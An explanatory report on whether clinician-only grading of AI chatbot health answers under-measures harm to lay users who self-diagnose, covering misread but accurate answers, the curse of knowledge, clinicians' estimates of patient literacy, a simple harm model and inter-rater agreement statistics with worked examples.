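# Lay and expert agreement in grading AI health answers, and whether expert-only grading under-measures harm to people who self-diagnose

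## What is graded, who grades it, and what is in dispute

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer health questions in prose, often for people trying to find out what is wrong with them. The companies that build chatbots and the researchers who study them mostly evaluate these answers by having clinicians score them. Sometimes a second AI model does the scoring, after its developers have checked that its scores track the clinicians'. Many of the people who act on the answers have no medical training, so clinicians' scores might miss some of the harm to them. Whether they do depends partly on what lay readers notice and do next, and partly on what a score is meant to measure.

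A quarter of American adults use chatbots to figure out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. The share rises to 34% when other reasons, such as making sense of lab results, are included. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health questions each week, though that count includes questions about insurance and healthy habits.

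Self-diagnosis means deciding what is wrong with oneself, and what to do about it, without a clinician. Most of the danger lies in deciding what to do, because someone who misidentifies an illness but goes to the right clinic will probably be diagnosed correctly there, while someone who stays at home may not be. Often no clinic is open at that moment. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside the hours of 8am to 5pm. That is less striking than it sounds, since more than 60% of the day falls outside those hours, but it does mean that the answer usually arrives when the doctor's office is closed. Some users have trouble seeing a provider at any hour. In a March 2026 KFF poll, 19% of those who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider.

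### Graders, correctness and harm

An expert grader is a clinician or other trained specialist who judges answers. A lay grader has no medical training but may be a patient. For example, an accountant with diabetes is a lay grader, even when grading answers about diabetes.

An answer is clinically correct if what it says agrees with current medical evidence and consensus. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google staff, uses nearly the same test, which it calls medical consensus. It treats safety separately because an answer can be right in every sentence and still be dangerous. Its example is accurate detail that helps someone to self-harm. An answer can also be correct but dangerous because it leaves out a warning sign.

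Potential harm is a grader's judgement that an answer could injure someone who followed it. Realised harm is the injury, delay or needless treatment that actually follows. A developer can collect thousands of judgements of potential harm in a week, but realised harm usually happens in private, with no researcher present. Occasionally a case reaches court. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a suit that a Florida man filed in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and that a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) then nearly killed him. In October, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy sued over her death, which came after she tapered off her medication. They allege that the chatbot gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice. These are allegations, but they show the kind of event a potential-harm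 score is meant to predict.

Clinicians' grades overstate harm if they flag an answer that no reader would follow. The worry about people who diagnose themselves is the opposite, that clinicians will pass an answer that readers misunderstand, and so understate the harm.

### From a sore calf to a decision

Suppose a 38-year-old woman types a question on her phone asking how best to treat a pulled muscle. She says that her left calf has been sore for three days and looks a bit puffy, and that she started running again last week. She doesn't mention that she flew home from Singapore on Sunday or that she takes the combined contraceptive pill, because neither seems to her related to her leg. The flight and the pill both raise the chance of a clot in a deep vein, which can travel to the lungs.

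Her omission is ordinary. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, point out that people seeking the cause of their symptoms may not know which facts would help to find it, whereas clinicians train in drawing those facts out. She has also partly diagnosed herself already, since she asks about treating a muscle.

The chatbot gives a long reply. It says a strain is the most likely cause, advises rest and ice, and tells her she can expect to run again in a week or two. In the fifth bullet point, it adds that swelling in one calf is occasionally a sign of a blood clot, and that anyone with warmth, redness or shortness of breath should get medical care promptly.

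She then reads the answer, sees "strain" in the first line, as she expected, and skims the rest. By the fifth bullet she is looking for stretches. She thinks of "swelling" as something more dramatic than being a bit puffy.

Finally, she ices the leg and decides to wait until after the weekend. This is a good choice if she has a strain, and it saves her an evening in a waiting room. But if she has a clot, she has under-triaged herself, meaning she has chosen less urgent care than her condition needs.

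Expert grading inspects the second of the four steps, which are message, answer, reading and act. The grader sees her message as she typed it, which mentions neither the flight nor the pill, and scores the chatbot's answer. Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, with questions much like hers. Thirty-four people at an American university put real or imagined health concerns to four chatbots, and nine board-certified physicians graded the 212 answers, with one physician per answer. They scored each answer from 0 to 5 on validity, quality of information, understanding and reasoning, and harm. About 76% of answers scored at least 3 for validity, and about 67% scored 2 or below for harm. These percentages describe chatbots from 2024 that developers have long since replaced, but the procedure is still typical.

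A physician might well give the calf answer a good mark, because it names the most likely cause, mentions the dangerous one and lists warning signs. A stricter physician might take marks off because the chatbot never asked about recent travel.

Clinician graders can take some account of how users read an answer and act on it. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues define safety by how users' interpretation of an answer, and what they then do or fail to do, might lead to harm, and they propose that graders weigh how severe and how likely that harm would be. For members of the public checking symptoms, they name two dangers: a missed red flag that leaves the person unaware of the need for urgent care, and an alarmist reply that causes needless anxiety. A clinician grading the answer given to the woman with the ice pack would therefore have to predict how she would read it and what she would do. The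 positions below differ over how far to trust such predictions.

### Leaving the grading to clinicians

The main argument for expert graders is that people who need a health answer generally can't spot the medical errors in it. The errors that hurt them are the ones they don't notice, and lay graders will miss the same ones. Marvin Kopka, who studies self-triage at the Technical University of Berlin, said in Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* that someone with no medical training has "no way to judge" whether a chatbot's answer is right.

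In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study with five physicians and ten lay people, the physicians' marks separated the better chatbots from the worse ones, while the lay people marked all of them favourably. Users' own satisfaction is about as undiscriminating. Pew Research Center found that only 5% of those who use chatbots for health call the information not too helpful or not at all helpful. In KFF's May poll, 44% of adults were not confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. Monthly users were more confident than everyone else (69% against 51%), but confidence is not a measure of skill.

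On this view, lay graders would reward fluency, which is worse than adding noise because a developer who tuned a chatbot to earn their marks would get one that is good at sounding right.

The large developers exclude lay graders in practice, though few people defend the exclusion as a principle. OpenAI relies on more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who help define a good answer and have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. Their feedback becomes rubrics, the written criteria against which the company scores its models. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues call expert review the highest-quality validation in their framework. They also want expert-made reference scores to check any LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades other models' answers, so what clinicians notice or overlook carries over to the LLM judge. They do let the public help write test questions.

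Disagreement among clinicians weakens any single physician's grade, but it doesn't show that a lay person would have caught the error. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say that two physicians commonly diverge by 30–40% or more on a rating task.

### Adding lay graders

The case for lay graders begins with the fact that clinicians have medical knowledge that an answer's reader lacks. A doctor notices the warning in an answer's fifth bullet because she knows it matters most, and she gives the answer credit for including it. A lay grader can report that the warning did not register, that she took "promptly" to mean some time next week, or that the advice assumed she had a family doctor when she has none. A clinician can try to guess at these reactions. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues ask for such guesses, since their criteria include whether the intended audience can understand the language,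 and their graders are clinicians and other specialists. This seems an odd choice, because members of that audience are easy to find.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, criticize a well-known earlier study that found ChatGPT's replies to patients' questions on an online forum better and more empathetic. They object that it took only the expert evaluator's viewpoint and neglected the public, who also have a stake. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, call for raters of varying backgrounds and expertise. They recruited physicians, specialists in health equity (the study of unfair differences in health between groups) and ordinary consumers. On one set of answers that all three groups rated, the equity specialists reported bias nearly three times as often as the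 physicians did. This is good evidence that physicians alone miss things, but weaker evidence for lay graders, because specialists in health equity are also experts.

Shekar and colleagues' results can be cited for this side and for the other. Their lay participants found inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers, and said they would tend to follow them. The two uses are compatible if lay graders have a different job from clinicians. A high trust rating for a wrong answer is worthless as a verdict on medical quality, but a safety team would want it as a warning that people will believe the answer. A clinician must already have established that the answer is wrong, which is why the proposal is to add lay graders to the panel, and hardly anyone wants them to replace the experts.

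### Testing behaviour instead

Some researchers think that both camps are arguing over the wrong instrument. A rating, whoever gives it, is an opinion about a text, and what matters for the woman with the sore calf is whether she goes to a clinic. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, set two conditions for a tool that helps people to choose their level of care: the advice must be accurate, and it must really improve users' decisions. Researchers had tested the first condition extensively and the second hardly at all. Since users make the final decision and may ignore even excellent advice, the second does not follow from the first, and the authors conclude that these systems need studying "with humans in the loop". In their own trial, people who read ChatGPT's advice chose the right level of care no more often than they had before reading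 it. (This is the same Kopka who doubts that lay people can judge correctness. One can hold that lay people make poor graders and also that grading is not enough.)

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) makes a more general version of the argument that is not specific to medicine. It criticizes the usual tests of AI models for being static, for assuming that all users are alike, and for having limited construct validity, which means that they may not measure what they are meant to measure. Its main concern is harm that builds up over repeated interaction, such as overreliance. The calf question shows that a single answer can mislead a grader even when the exchange lasts only one evening. The woman might have written back to ask whether she could run on Saturday, and the reply could have weakened the warning or reinforced it.

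Studies of how people act on AI health answers, however, usually record a stated decision or an impression rather than actual harm. In the trial by Kopka and colleagues, participants considered written cases of other people's symptoms and read a reply the researchers had obtained beforehand, so their own health was not at stake. Sayres and colleagues had people ask a chatbot their own health questions but, responsibly, told them not to act on the answers, so the study could not measure whether they otherwise would have. These studies are also small. The Kopka trial put 27 cases to 600 people, which is large for the field but tiny compared with 700,000 physician reviews.

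The camps accept many of each other's points. Pfohl and colleagues state that their ratings do not replace evaluations of what happens downstream in particular uses and populations. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues hope that monitoring will in the long term extend to users' health outcomes. Kopka and colleagues still require the advice to be accurate, and they need some expert standard to determine which level of care was right. The camps still disagree about what a developer may claim about the safety of untrained users when the only evidence is good ratings from clinicians.

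## Whether the grader's knowledge changes what counts as correct

A developer that reports good marks from clinicians is mostly reporting that its answers are correct. How much we can infer from those marks about safety for untrained readers depends on whether the same answer can be correct for a doctor but wrong for the person who asked.

The simplest view is that a grader's knowledge affects how well they can tell true claims from false ones, but not which claims are true. For example, antibiotics don't cure colds. A plumber who marks that statement wrong because antibiotics have always cleared up his own colds is mistaken, since the colds went away by themselves, and his mark is no evidence against the answer. On this view, lay graders are just less accurate than clinicians, and a developer should go with the clinicians where the two disagree.

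This view overlooks what people infer from an answer beyond its claims. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually wants to know what to do, and takes from the answer some idea of how urgent the rash is, what to do next and what they can safely ignore. The cardiologist and the plumber could agree on every claim in the answer and still disagree about whether to phone someone tonight. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of this in 1975. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to help, and so has mentioned what matters and left out what doesn't. They draw conclusions from the omissions and emphasis as well as from the words, and those conclusions depend on what they already know.

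The two views are closer than they look, because a claim about how a reader will interpret an answer, such as "This reader will take the answer to mean that she can wait", is also true or false regardless of who considers it. A defender of expert grading can therefore admit that accurate answers sometimes mislead, and ask clinicians to check the reader's likely interpretation too. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues' definition of safety already includes this. Whether clinicians can predict well how people without their training will read an answer is still an empirical question.

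### Accurate answers that mislead

Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, looked for answers that were misleading overall even though each line was accurate. They sent 178 health queries to Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results, and to Perplexity, an AI search engine. Both write answers from web pages they retrieve and cite, a method developers adopted partly to reduce invented facts.

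Some of the queries concerned 13 diagnoses that the medical literature largely treats as controversial. When the researchers searched for a condition's name alone, Google's and Perplexity's answers always mentioned the controversy. When they searched for its symptoms instead, Google's answers mentioned it for 56% of queries and Perplexity's for 69%. The remaining answers listed the symptoms without comment, and a reader would naturally conclude from them that the disease is established.

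Queries about the complications of 28 medical procedures, such as breast biopsies, had a similar result. Only about one answer in twenty included any statistics on how rare the complications were, and at most one in ten mentioned any benefits of the procedure. An accurate list of complications could still frighten someone out of a biopsy she needs. The researchers also asked why a procedure was safe and then why it was dangerous, and the two answers cited largely different web pages.

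Sometimes a single word caused the problem, as when an AI Overview described a "significant" increase in undiagnosed diabetes where its source gave a rise from 10.3% to 11.6%. Researchers use "significant" to mean that chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise, but most other people take it to mean large. A clinician who knows the technical meaning could easily, and rightly, grade the claim as correct.

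Wong and colleagues did not show these answers to patients, so they established what the answers left out but only inferred the misunderstanding. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to label the answers and spot-checked its work. Both products have changed since early 2025. The team designed the queries with help from physicians, who had seen what patients did after reading about their health online. This favours expert graders, since clinicians can evidently notice this kind of failure, at least when they look for it.

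Wong and colleagues also discuss a respectable case for the literal answer. A woman who searches for the complications of a hysterectomy may have just heard about the benefits from her surgeon, and might find it patronising to be told them again. They reply that people tend to search in ways that confirm what they already think, and that health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information, only partly protects them. That seems right for most users. But the objection makes grading harder for lay people and experts alike, because a bare list of complications is a good answer for this woman but a bad one for somebody who types the same words without having seen a surgeon.

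### "See a doctor if it persists"

Suppose a 58-year-old smoker has been hoarse on and off for a month and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot says hoarseness usually comes from a virus or straining the voice. It suggests rest and plenty of water, and ends with "see a doctor if it persists". Lasting hoarseness can also be a sign of cancer of the larynx, especially in smokers.

A clinician takes the last line to mean that the man should make an appointment if he has been hoarse for about three weeks, counted from the day the hoarseness began. She knows that the count continues even if his voice recovers for a weekend and then goes again. She also knows that he shouldn't wait at all if he has symptoms such as coughing up blood or struggling to breathe. On her reading, he is already overdue for an appointment and the chatbot has told him to make one, so the answer is correct, if rather brief.

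The man is worried, and he hasn't been told how long counts as persisting. He starts counting tonight because he has only just heard about the rest and water and wants to give them a fair try. His voice was nearly normal on Sunday, so he doesn't think the problem has persisted. He also hears "if" as "only if", as a teenager does when told "I'll pay you if you mow the lawn". So he takes the line as permission to stay away from the doctor for now, and is relieved. Another worried man might focus on "see a doctor" and spend the night in an emergency department. He would lose sleep and money, but that mistake probably wouldn't put his larynx at risk.

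Supporters of clinician grading can reasonably reply that clinicians could write and apply a rubric requiring any advice to wait to include a number of weeks and a day to count from. This would improve the chatbot's answers, but someone first has to notice that the number is missing. The clinician would have trouble noticing because she supplied the number herself as she read.

### The curse of knowledge

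Psychologists and economists have a name for her difficulty. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, use "curse of knowledge" for the failure of better-informed people to ignore what they know when they predict the judgements of people who know less. They write it as a weighted average:

predicted judgement = w × (what the informed person believes) + (1 − w) × (what the uninformed person actually believes)

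The informed person predicts perfectly if w is 0 and assumes that everybody knows what she knows if w is 1. In the hoarse man's case, if the clinician takes "persists" to mean three weeks, the typical reader takes it to mean seven, and w is one half (the seven weeks and the value of w are invented), she will predict that readers wait five weeks. Because she allows for only half of their ignorance, she will judge the answer to be safer than it is.

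In the experiment, 51 business students read investors' reports on eight real companies and predicted each company's earnings for 1980. Other students got the same reports with the true 1980 earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. They earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of that average, so it paid to ignore the true earnings, but their guesses still drifted towards them. Telling some of them the first group's actual average after each guess made no difference. The bias fell by about half in groups that traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, apparently because the less biased traders were more active.

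A clinician grading chatbot answers has no such market to correct her, and she usually gets no feedback on what the reader did. But the subjects here were small groups of business students thinking about company earnings, so applying the result to medicine is an analogy. Camerer and colleagues do cite a related medical finding, that after public discussion of a case, doctors think the disease was easier to diagnose than it was.

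The result most relevant to lay graders is in a footnote. To check their method, the researchers asked 31 more students, who had not seen the true earnings, to guess the first group's average prediction. Their guesses showed no bias, unlike those of people who knew the earnings. If the same holds for health answers, a lay grader who is very bad at judging whether an answer is true could still be better than a doctor at predicting how other lay people will interpret it.

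Telling the doctor to set her knowledge aside may not be enough. *The curse of knowledge when predicting others' knowledge* (2022) reports four experiments in which participants studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know each answer. When participants had to answer a question themselves before estimating, studying the facts made them worse at judging both novices' overall knowledge and which questions novices would find hard. Getting them to rely less on their own knowledge did not improve their estimates. One explanation is that struggling with a question is a good clue that others will struggle too, and learning the answer removes that clue. A doctor who learned long ago that hoarseness can mean cancer may lack that clue, even if she tries to imagine not knowing it.

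But experts sometimes underestimate what lay people know. Bromme, Rambow and Nückles reported in 2001 that computer experts, asked how many lay people would know various specialist terms, gave more cautious estimates than lay people did. For terms that most lay people knew, the experts' estimates were too low. Awareness of their own expertise can apparently lead experts to exaggerate how exclusive it is. A clinician who did this would mark answers down for using words that nearly everyone understands, and would overstate the harm.

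*Experten-Laien-Kommunikation im Wissensmanagement*, a German book chapter by Bromme, Jucks and Rambow on communication between experts and lay people, explains why the mismatch is hard to repair. A message gets its meaning from the frame of reference that each person brings to it. In conversation, people gradually align their frames through nods, frowns and follow-up questions. A clinician grading a finished answer gets no such feedback from the reader. Lay people also organise what they know into theories of their own, and often interpret new information to fit a theory when they ought to revise it, as the woman with the sore calf did with the warning about swelling.

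Bromme and colleagues also report that skill at communicating with lay people is largely independent of professional competence. A developer who recruits the best diagnosticians as graders may therefore get excellent judgements of correctness, but those graders won't necessarily be good at foreseeing how a lay reader might misread an answer.

### How well clinicians judge what patients can read

This would matter less if clinicians learned from experience what patients can understand. Researchers have tested whether they do by asking them to estimate the health literacy of people they have just treated.

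Kelly and Haidet (2007), in *Physician overestimation of patient literacy*, compared 12 primary care physicians' estimates of patients' literacy with the literacy scores of 100 patients at a veterans' hospital in Houston. The physicians overestimated the literacy of 54% of African American patients, 11% of white patients and 36% of other patients. Patients' scores did not differ significantly by race, so differences in reading ability don't explain why the physicians overestimated some groups more often. If graders make the same error, their marks will be least reliable for the patients whose literacy doctors most often overestimate.

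Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt (2020), in *The Agreement between Patients’ and Healthcare Professionals’ Assessment of Patients’ Health Literacy*, reviewed seven studies of this kind, including Kelly and Haidet's. Across all 100 patients in that study, physicians overestimated the health literacy of a quarter, underestimated that of 15% and were right about the rest. Many patients were at similar levels, so guesses would often have been right too. The physicians scored 0.19 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

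Nurses did worse in a 2013 study by Dickens and colleagues, which is also in the review. Northwestern University's project page *Health Literacy* describes the method. Thirty nurses on two hospital heart units estimated the literacy of 65 patients who would soon go home with instructions to follow. The patients also took a short test called the Newest Vital Sign, which showed that 63% of them very probably had limited literacy. The nurses rated 22% of patients as having adequate literacy when the test had placed them lower, and agreement between the nurses and the test was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.09).

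Six of the seven studies found that clinicians often overestimated their patients' health literacy. In the exception, by Lindau and colleagues, physicians if anything slightly underestimated it, judging 41% of patients to have inadequate literacy, compared with 35% by the test (kappa = 0.43). *A cross-sectional analysis of health literacy* (2021), a later study, found clearer underestimation, with family doctors rating patients' literacy below the patients' own rating in 39.0% of cases and above it in 22.9%. The patients may have overrated themselves, since their literacy wasn't tested. But Storms and colleagues, in the review, also relied on patients' own ratings and found that doctors overestimated about a third of patients.

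The evidence for a general tendency to overestimate is therefore decent but mixed, while the evidence that clinicians are often wrong about individual patients is strong. Neither error is quite the same as misjudging how someone will understand a particular sentence. Kelly and Haidet's test checks whether a person can recognise and read aloud 66 health-related words, and a man could read "persists" aloud perfectly and still start counting on the wrong day. On the other hand, all these clinicians had met the patient, whereas someone grading a chatbot's answer has only a few typed lines from a stranger.

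### Weighing misread answers against caught errors

Expert grades understate harm when users misread correct answers, and overstate it when users notice that an answer is wrong and don't act on it. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when the first effect outweighs the second.

Let e be the share of answers that are clinically wrong, d the share of wrong answers that users catch, and m the share of right answers that still lead to a wrong act. A wrong answer does damage when the user fails to catch it, which happens in e(1 − d) of cases. A right answer does damage when the user misreads it, which happens in (1 − e)m of cases. So the share of answers that lead to harmful acts is

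e(1 − d) + (1 − e)m

A clinician who grades only for correctness reports e, the share of answers that are wrong. This under-measures harm only if (1 − e)m is greater than e·d, where m is the share of correct answers that still harm the reader and d is the share of wrong answers that do not.

If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong (e = 10%) and users catch 40 of them (d = 40%), the other 60 lead to harmful acts. If users also go wrong on 5% of the 900 right answers (m = 5%), that adds 45, for a total of 105, or 10.5%, so the graders' figure of 10% slightly understates the harm. If m is 2%, that adds only 18, for a total of 78, or 7.8%, and the graders' figure overstates the harm. The graders' figure matches the harm rate when m is about 4.4%.

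Even at break-even, where the graders get the total number of harmful acts right, 40 of the 100 acts follow answers that they passed. If a developer used their marks to correct every wrong answer and did nothing else, the answers would get a perfect score but still lead to about 44 harmful acts per 1,000 answers.

The break-even point moves a good deal with e and d:

| Answers that are wrong (e) | Wrong answers that users catch (d) | Break-even m |
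|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.2% |

As chatbots improve and e falls, it takes less misreading for expert grades to understate the harm. When e was 10% and m was 2%, expert grades overstated the harm, but if e falls to 2% and m stays the same, graders report 20 bad answers per 1,000 while users commit about 32 harmful acts. Expert grades therefore become a poorer guide to the remaining harm as answers become more medically accurate, unless the answers also become harder to misread.

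People usually defend clinician-only grading by saying that lay people can't spot medical errors. If they can't, d is low, and few caught errors offset the answers they misread. Missing errors is a good reason not to let lay people judge correctness, but it is also a reason to doubt that clinicians' marks err on the side of caution. Real values for d would have to come from studies of how often lay people detect wrong answers, and for m from studies of how often they misunderstand right ones.

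The model's most important omission is severity. It counts a wasted bottle of throat spray and a missed cancer as one harmful act each. If the acts that follow misread answers are on average half as harmful as those that follow wrong answers, the break-even m in the first example doubles to about 8.9%. If they are three times as harmful, it drops to about 1.5%. There is no obvious reason to expect either ratio, since a wrong dose can kill quickly, but a vague "if it persists" tends to do harm when the illness is serious.

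The model also treats m as a single number, although readers differ. Suppose 80% of users go wrong on 2% of correct answers, and the other 20% go wrong on 15%, perhaps because they read poorly or are reading in a second language. The average is then 4.6%, just above break-even, even though most users are well below it.

The line between clinical error (e) and misreading (m) also depends on the rubric. If a strict grader fails the hoarseness answer for its missing number, some of what a more lenient grader would count as misreading becomes clinical error. Graders who score potential harm may also ignore errors that would hurt nobody, in which case the rate they report is lower than e.

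Finally, the model counts harmful acts but does not compare them with what people would have done without a chatbot. The hoarse man had already waited a month before he typed his question, and he might well have waited another even if he had received no advice.

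## How agreement between graders is measured

Every quantity in that model depends on somebody's judgement. Clinicians decide which answers are wrong, and researchers decide whether a reader caught an error or misread a correct answer. Graders often disagree about the same answer, so studies usually report inter-rater agreement, which is how often different graders give the same item the same score.

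Agreement between graders can be measured in several ways, which can give very different results for the same marks. When Pfohl and colleagues had three physicians mark each answer for inaccuracy about particular groups of people, the physicians' agreement was 0.983 by one statistic, where 1 is perfect, and −0.004 by another, which is no better than chance. Both calculations were correct, but either number alone would give a very incomplete picture of the agreement.

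### Percent agreement and the correction for chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two graders give the same label. With three or more graders, it is the share of all pairs of labels on the same item that match. For example, if one of three doctors flags an answer as harmful and the other two pass it, only one of the three pairs of doctors agrees.

Graders also agree by luck. Two people who flag answers by tossing a coin will agree on half of them. Two people who each flag one answer in 20 at random will agree on about 90%, nearly always because neither flagged the answer. Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond this level, and most of the statistics for it have the same form:

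agreement = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is percent agreement written as a fraction, and C is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 if the graders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often. The statistics in this family differ in how they estimate C.

Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, measures agreement between two graders who mark the same items. If one doctor flags 10% of answers and another flags 20%, they would both flag 2% and both pass 72% by chance, so the agreement expected by chance, C, is 0.74. Kappa calculates C from each grader's own rate, so it suits a fixed pair, such as one clinician and one LLM judge.

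Fleiss's kappa (1971) measures agreement among three or more graders, who may be different people for different items. It estimates chance agreement from the share of flags among all the marks, regardless of who gave them.

Randolph's kappa sets C at one divided by the number of labels, so it is always 0.5 for a yes/no flag. It fits best when nobody has told the graders how many answers to flag. But C depends on labels that graders may never use. If a researcher adds a "severely harmful" option and no one picks it, C drops from a half to a third and agreement appears to improve.

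Gwet (2008) proposed AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. He assumes that graders agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. Guesses would spread the marks evenly across the labels, so if nearly all the marks fall under one label, he infers that few were guesses and sets C low.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

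alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement, the average difference between marks on the same item, with expected disagreement, the average difference between marks picked at random from the whole dataset. It works even when some marks are missing, and it can count large differences more heavily than small ones. On a five-point scale, researchers usually square the difference, so a 5 and a 1 count as sixteen times the disagreement of a 5 and a 4. For a yes/no flag with no missing marks, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss's kappa.

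In the table, f is the share of marks that are flags, and f₁ and f₂ are the shares for two individual graders.

| Statistic | C for a yes/no flag | C for q labels | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No correction | No correction | As a first look, alongside another statistic |
| Cohen's kappa | f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) | Sum over labels of one grader's share times the other's | Two fixed graders |
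| Fleiss's kappa | f² + (1 − f)² | Sum of the squared shares | Three or more graders, who may vary by item |
| Randolph's kappa | 1/2 | 1/q | Graders free to use any label as often as they like |
| AC1 | 2f(1 − f) | Sum of share × (1 − share), divided by q − 1 | Very common or rare labels, if graders seldom guess |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Uses disagreement | Uses disagreement | Missing marks, or scales with near misses |

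### A worked example with harm flags

In the German study *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), three physicians judged whether each of 100 ChatGPT answers contained potentially harmful advice. Of these answers, 84 received no flags, 15 received one, and one received two. The agreement statistics that follow were calculated for this report from those counts and are not results of the study.

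Percent agreement (A) is the share of physician pairs in which both gave an answer the same mark. Three physicians make three pairs per answer, or 300 pairs for the 100 answers. The 84 unflagged answers supply 252 matching pairs. One or two physicians flagged each of the other 16 answers, so two of the three gave the same mark and each answer supplies one matching pair. That makes 268 matching pairs out of 300, so A = 0.8933.

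Next comes the share of flags. The physicians raised 15 + 2 = 17 flags in 300 marks, so f = 0.0567.

| Statistic | C | (A − C) / (1 − C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.0567² + 0.9433² = 0.8931 | 0.0002 / 0.1069 | 0.002 |
| Randolph's kappa | 1/2 | 0.3933 / 0.5 | 0.79 |
| AC1 | 2 × 0.0567 × 0.9433 = 0.1069 | 0.7864 / 0.8931 | 0.88 |

Krippendorff's alpha is about 0.01. Cohen's kappa isn't suitable because each medical specialty had its own three physicians and the published counts don't show which physician raised each flag.

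So the same physicians agreed very well or not at all, depending on the statistic. Researchers often describe such numbers using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the scale is inappropriate for AC1, whose values are not comparable with kappa's. Calling the 0.88 "almost perfect" would therefore be a mistake.

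If the physicians had flagged answers at random, each with a 5.67% chance of flagging any given answer regardless of its content, we would expect about 83.9 out of 100 answers to have no flag, 15.1 to have one, 0.9 to have two and almost none to have three. The actual counts were 84, 15, 1 and 0.

If one physician flagged an answer as harmful, the chance that a given colleague had also flagged it was 2 in 34, or 5.9%. The chance of a flag on any answer was 5.7%, so one physician's flag was almost no help in predicting another's. Almost all of the 89% agreement came from physicians agreeing that an answer was fine.

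The near-zero kappa is imprecise because it rests on only 17 flags. If two of the single flags had fallen on the same answer, kappa would have been 0.06. If all 17 had fallen on six answers, five flagged by all three physicians and one by two, kappa would have been 0.94 and percent agreement 99.3%. Percent agreement differs by only about ten points between randomly scattered flags and near-unanimous ones, so a figure like 89% makes agreement seem much stronger than it is.

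### Why kappa falls when a label is rare

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in 1990 as one of two "paradoxes" of kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates it with two invented pairs of graders, each agreeing on 85 of 100 items. The pair that says yes to about half the items has a kappa of 0.70, while the pair that says yes to nearly nine in ten has a kappa of 0.32. Kappa is also lower when graders say yes very rarely, because in both cases chance alone would produce a lot of agreement.

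The other paradox is that, at the same level of agreement, kappa can be higher when two graders differ more in how often they say yes. If they agree on 60 of 100 items, kappa is 0.13 when one says yes to 60 items and the other to 70, but 0.26 when one says yes to 60 and the other to 30. A lay grader who flags far fewer answers than a doctor could therefore get a higher kappa than one who flags about as many, even if both agree with the doctor equally often.

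Gwet shows algebraically where the rare-label problem comes from. Suppose that two graders each judge 95% of harmful answers and 95% of harmless answers correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 90.5% of answers however many of the answers are harmful. Kappa, however, depends heavily on how many are harmful. His formulas give these values:

| Answers that are truly harmful | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Randolph's kappa | AC1 |
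|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The graders are equally skilled in the top and bottom rows, so Gwet considers this a defect in kappa, but their flags are much less useful in the bottom row. If 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, each grader catches nine or ten of them and also wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so five flags in six are false alarms. Kappa is low because the two graders' false alarms rarely fall on the same answers, which makes a flag from one grader a poor predictor of a flag from the other.

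Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested agreement statistics on a task with known answers. More than 300 people compared the lengths of bars on a screen, and the researchers resampled their judgements into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings. They defined true reliability as agreement minus the agreement due to guessing, which they could calculate because they knew the right answers. When one label was correct 99% of the time, true reliability averaged 0.56, while Cohen's kappa averaged 0.04, AC1 0.62 and percent agreement 0.69. Across all sessions, percent agreement predicted true reliability best.

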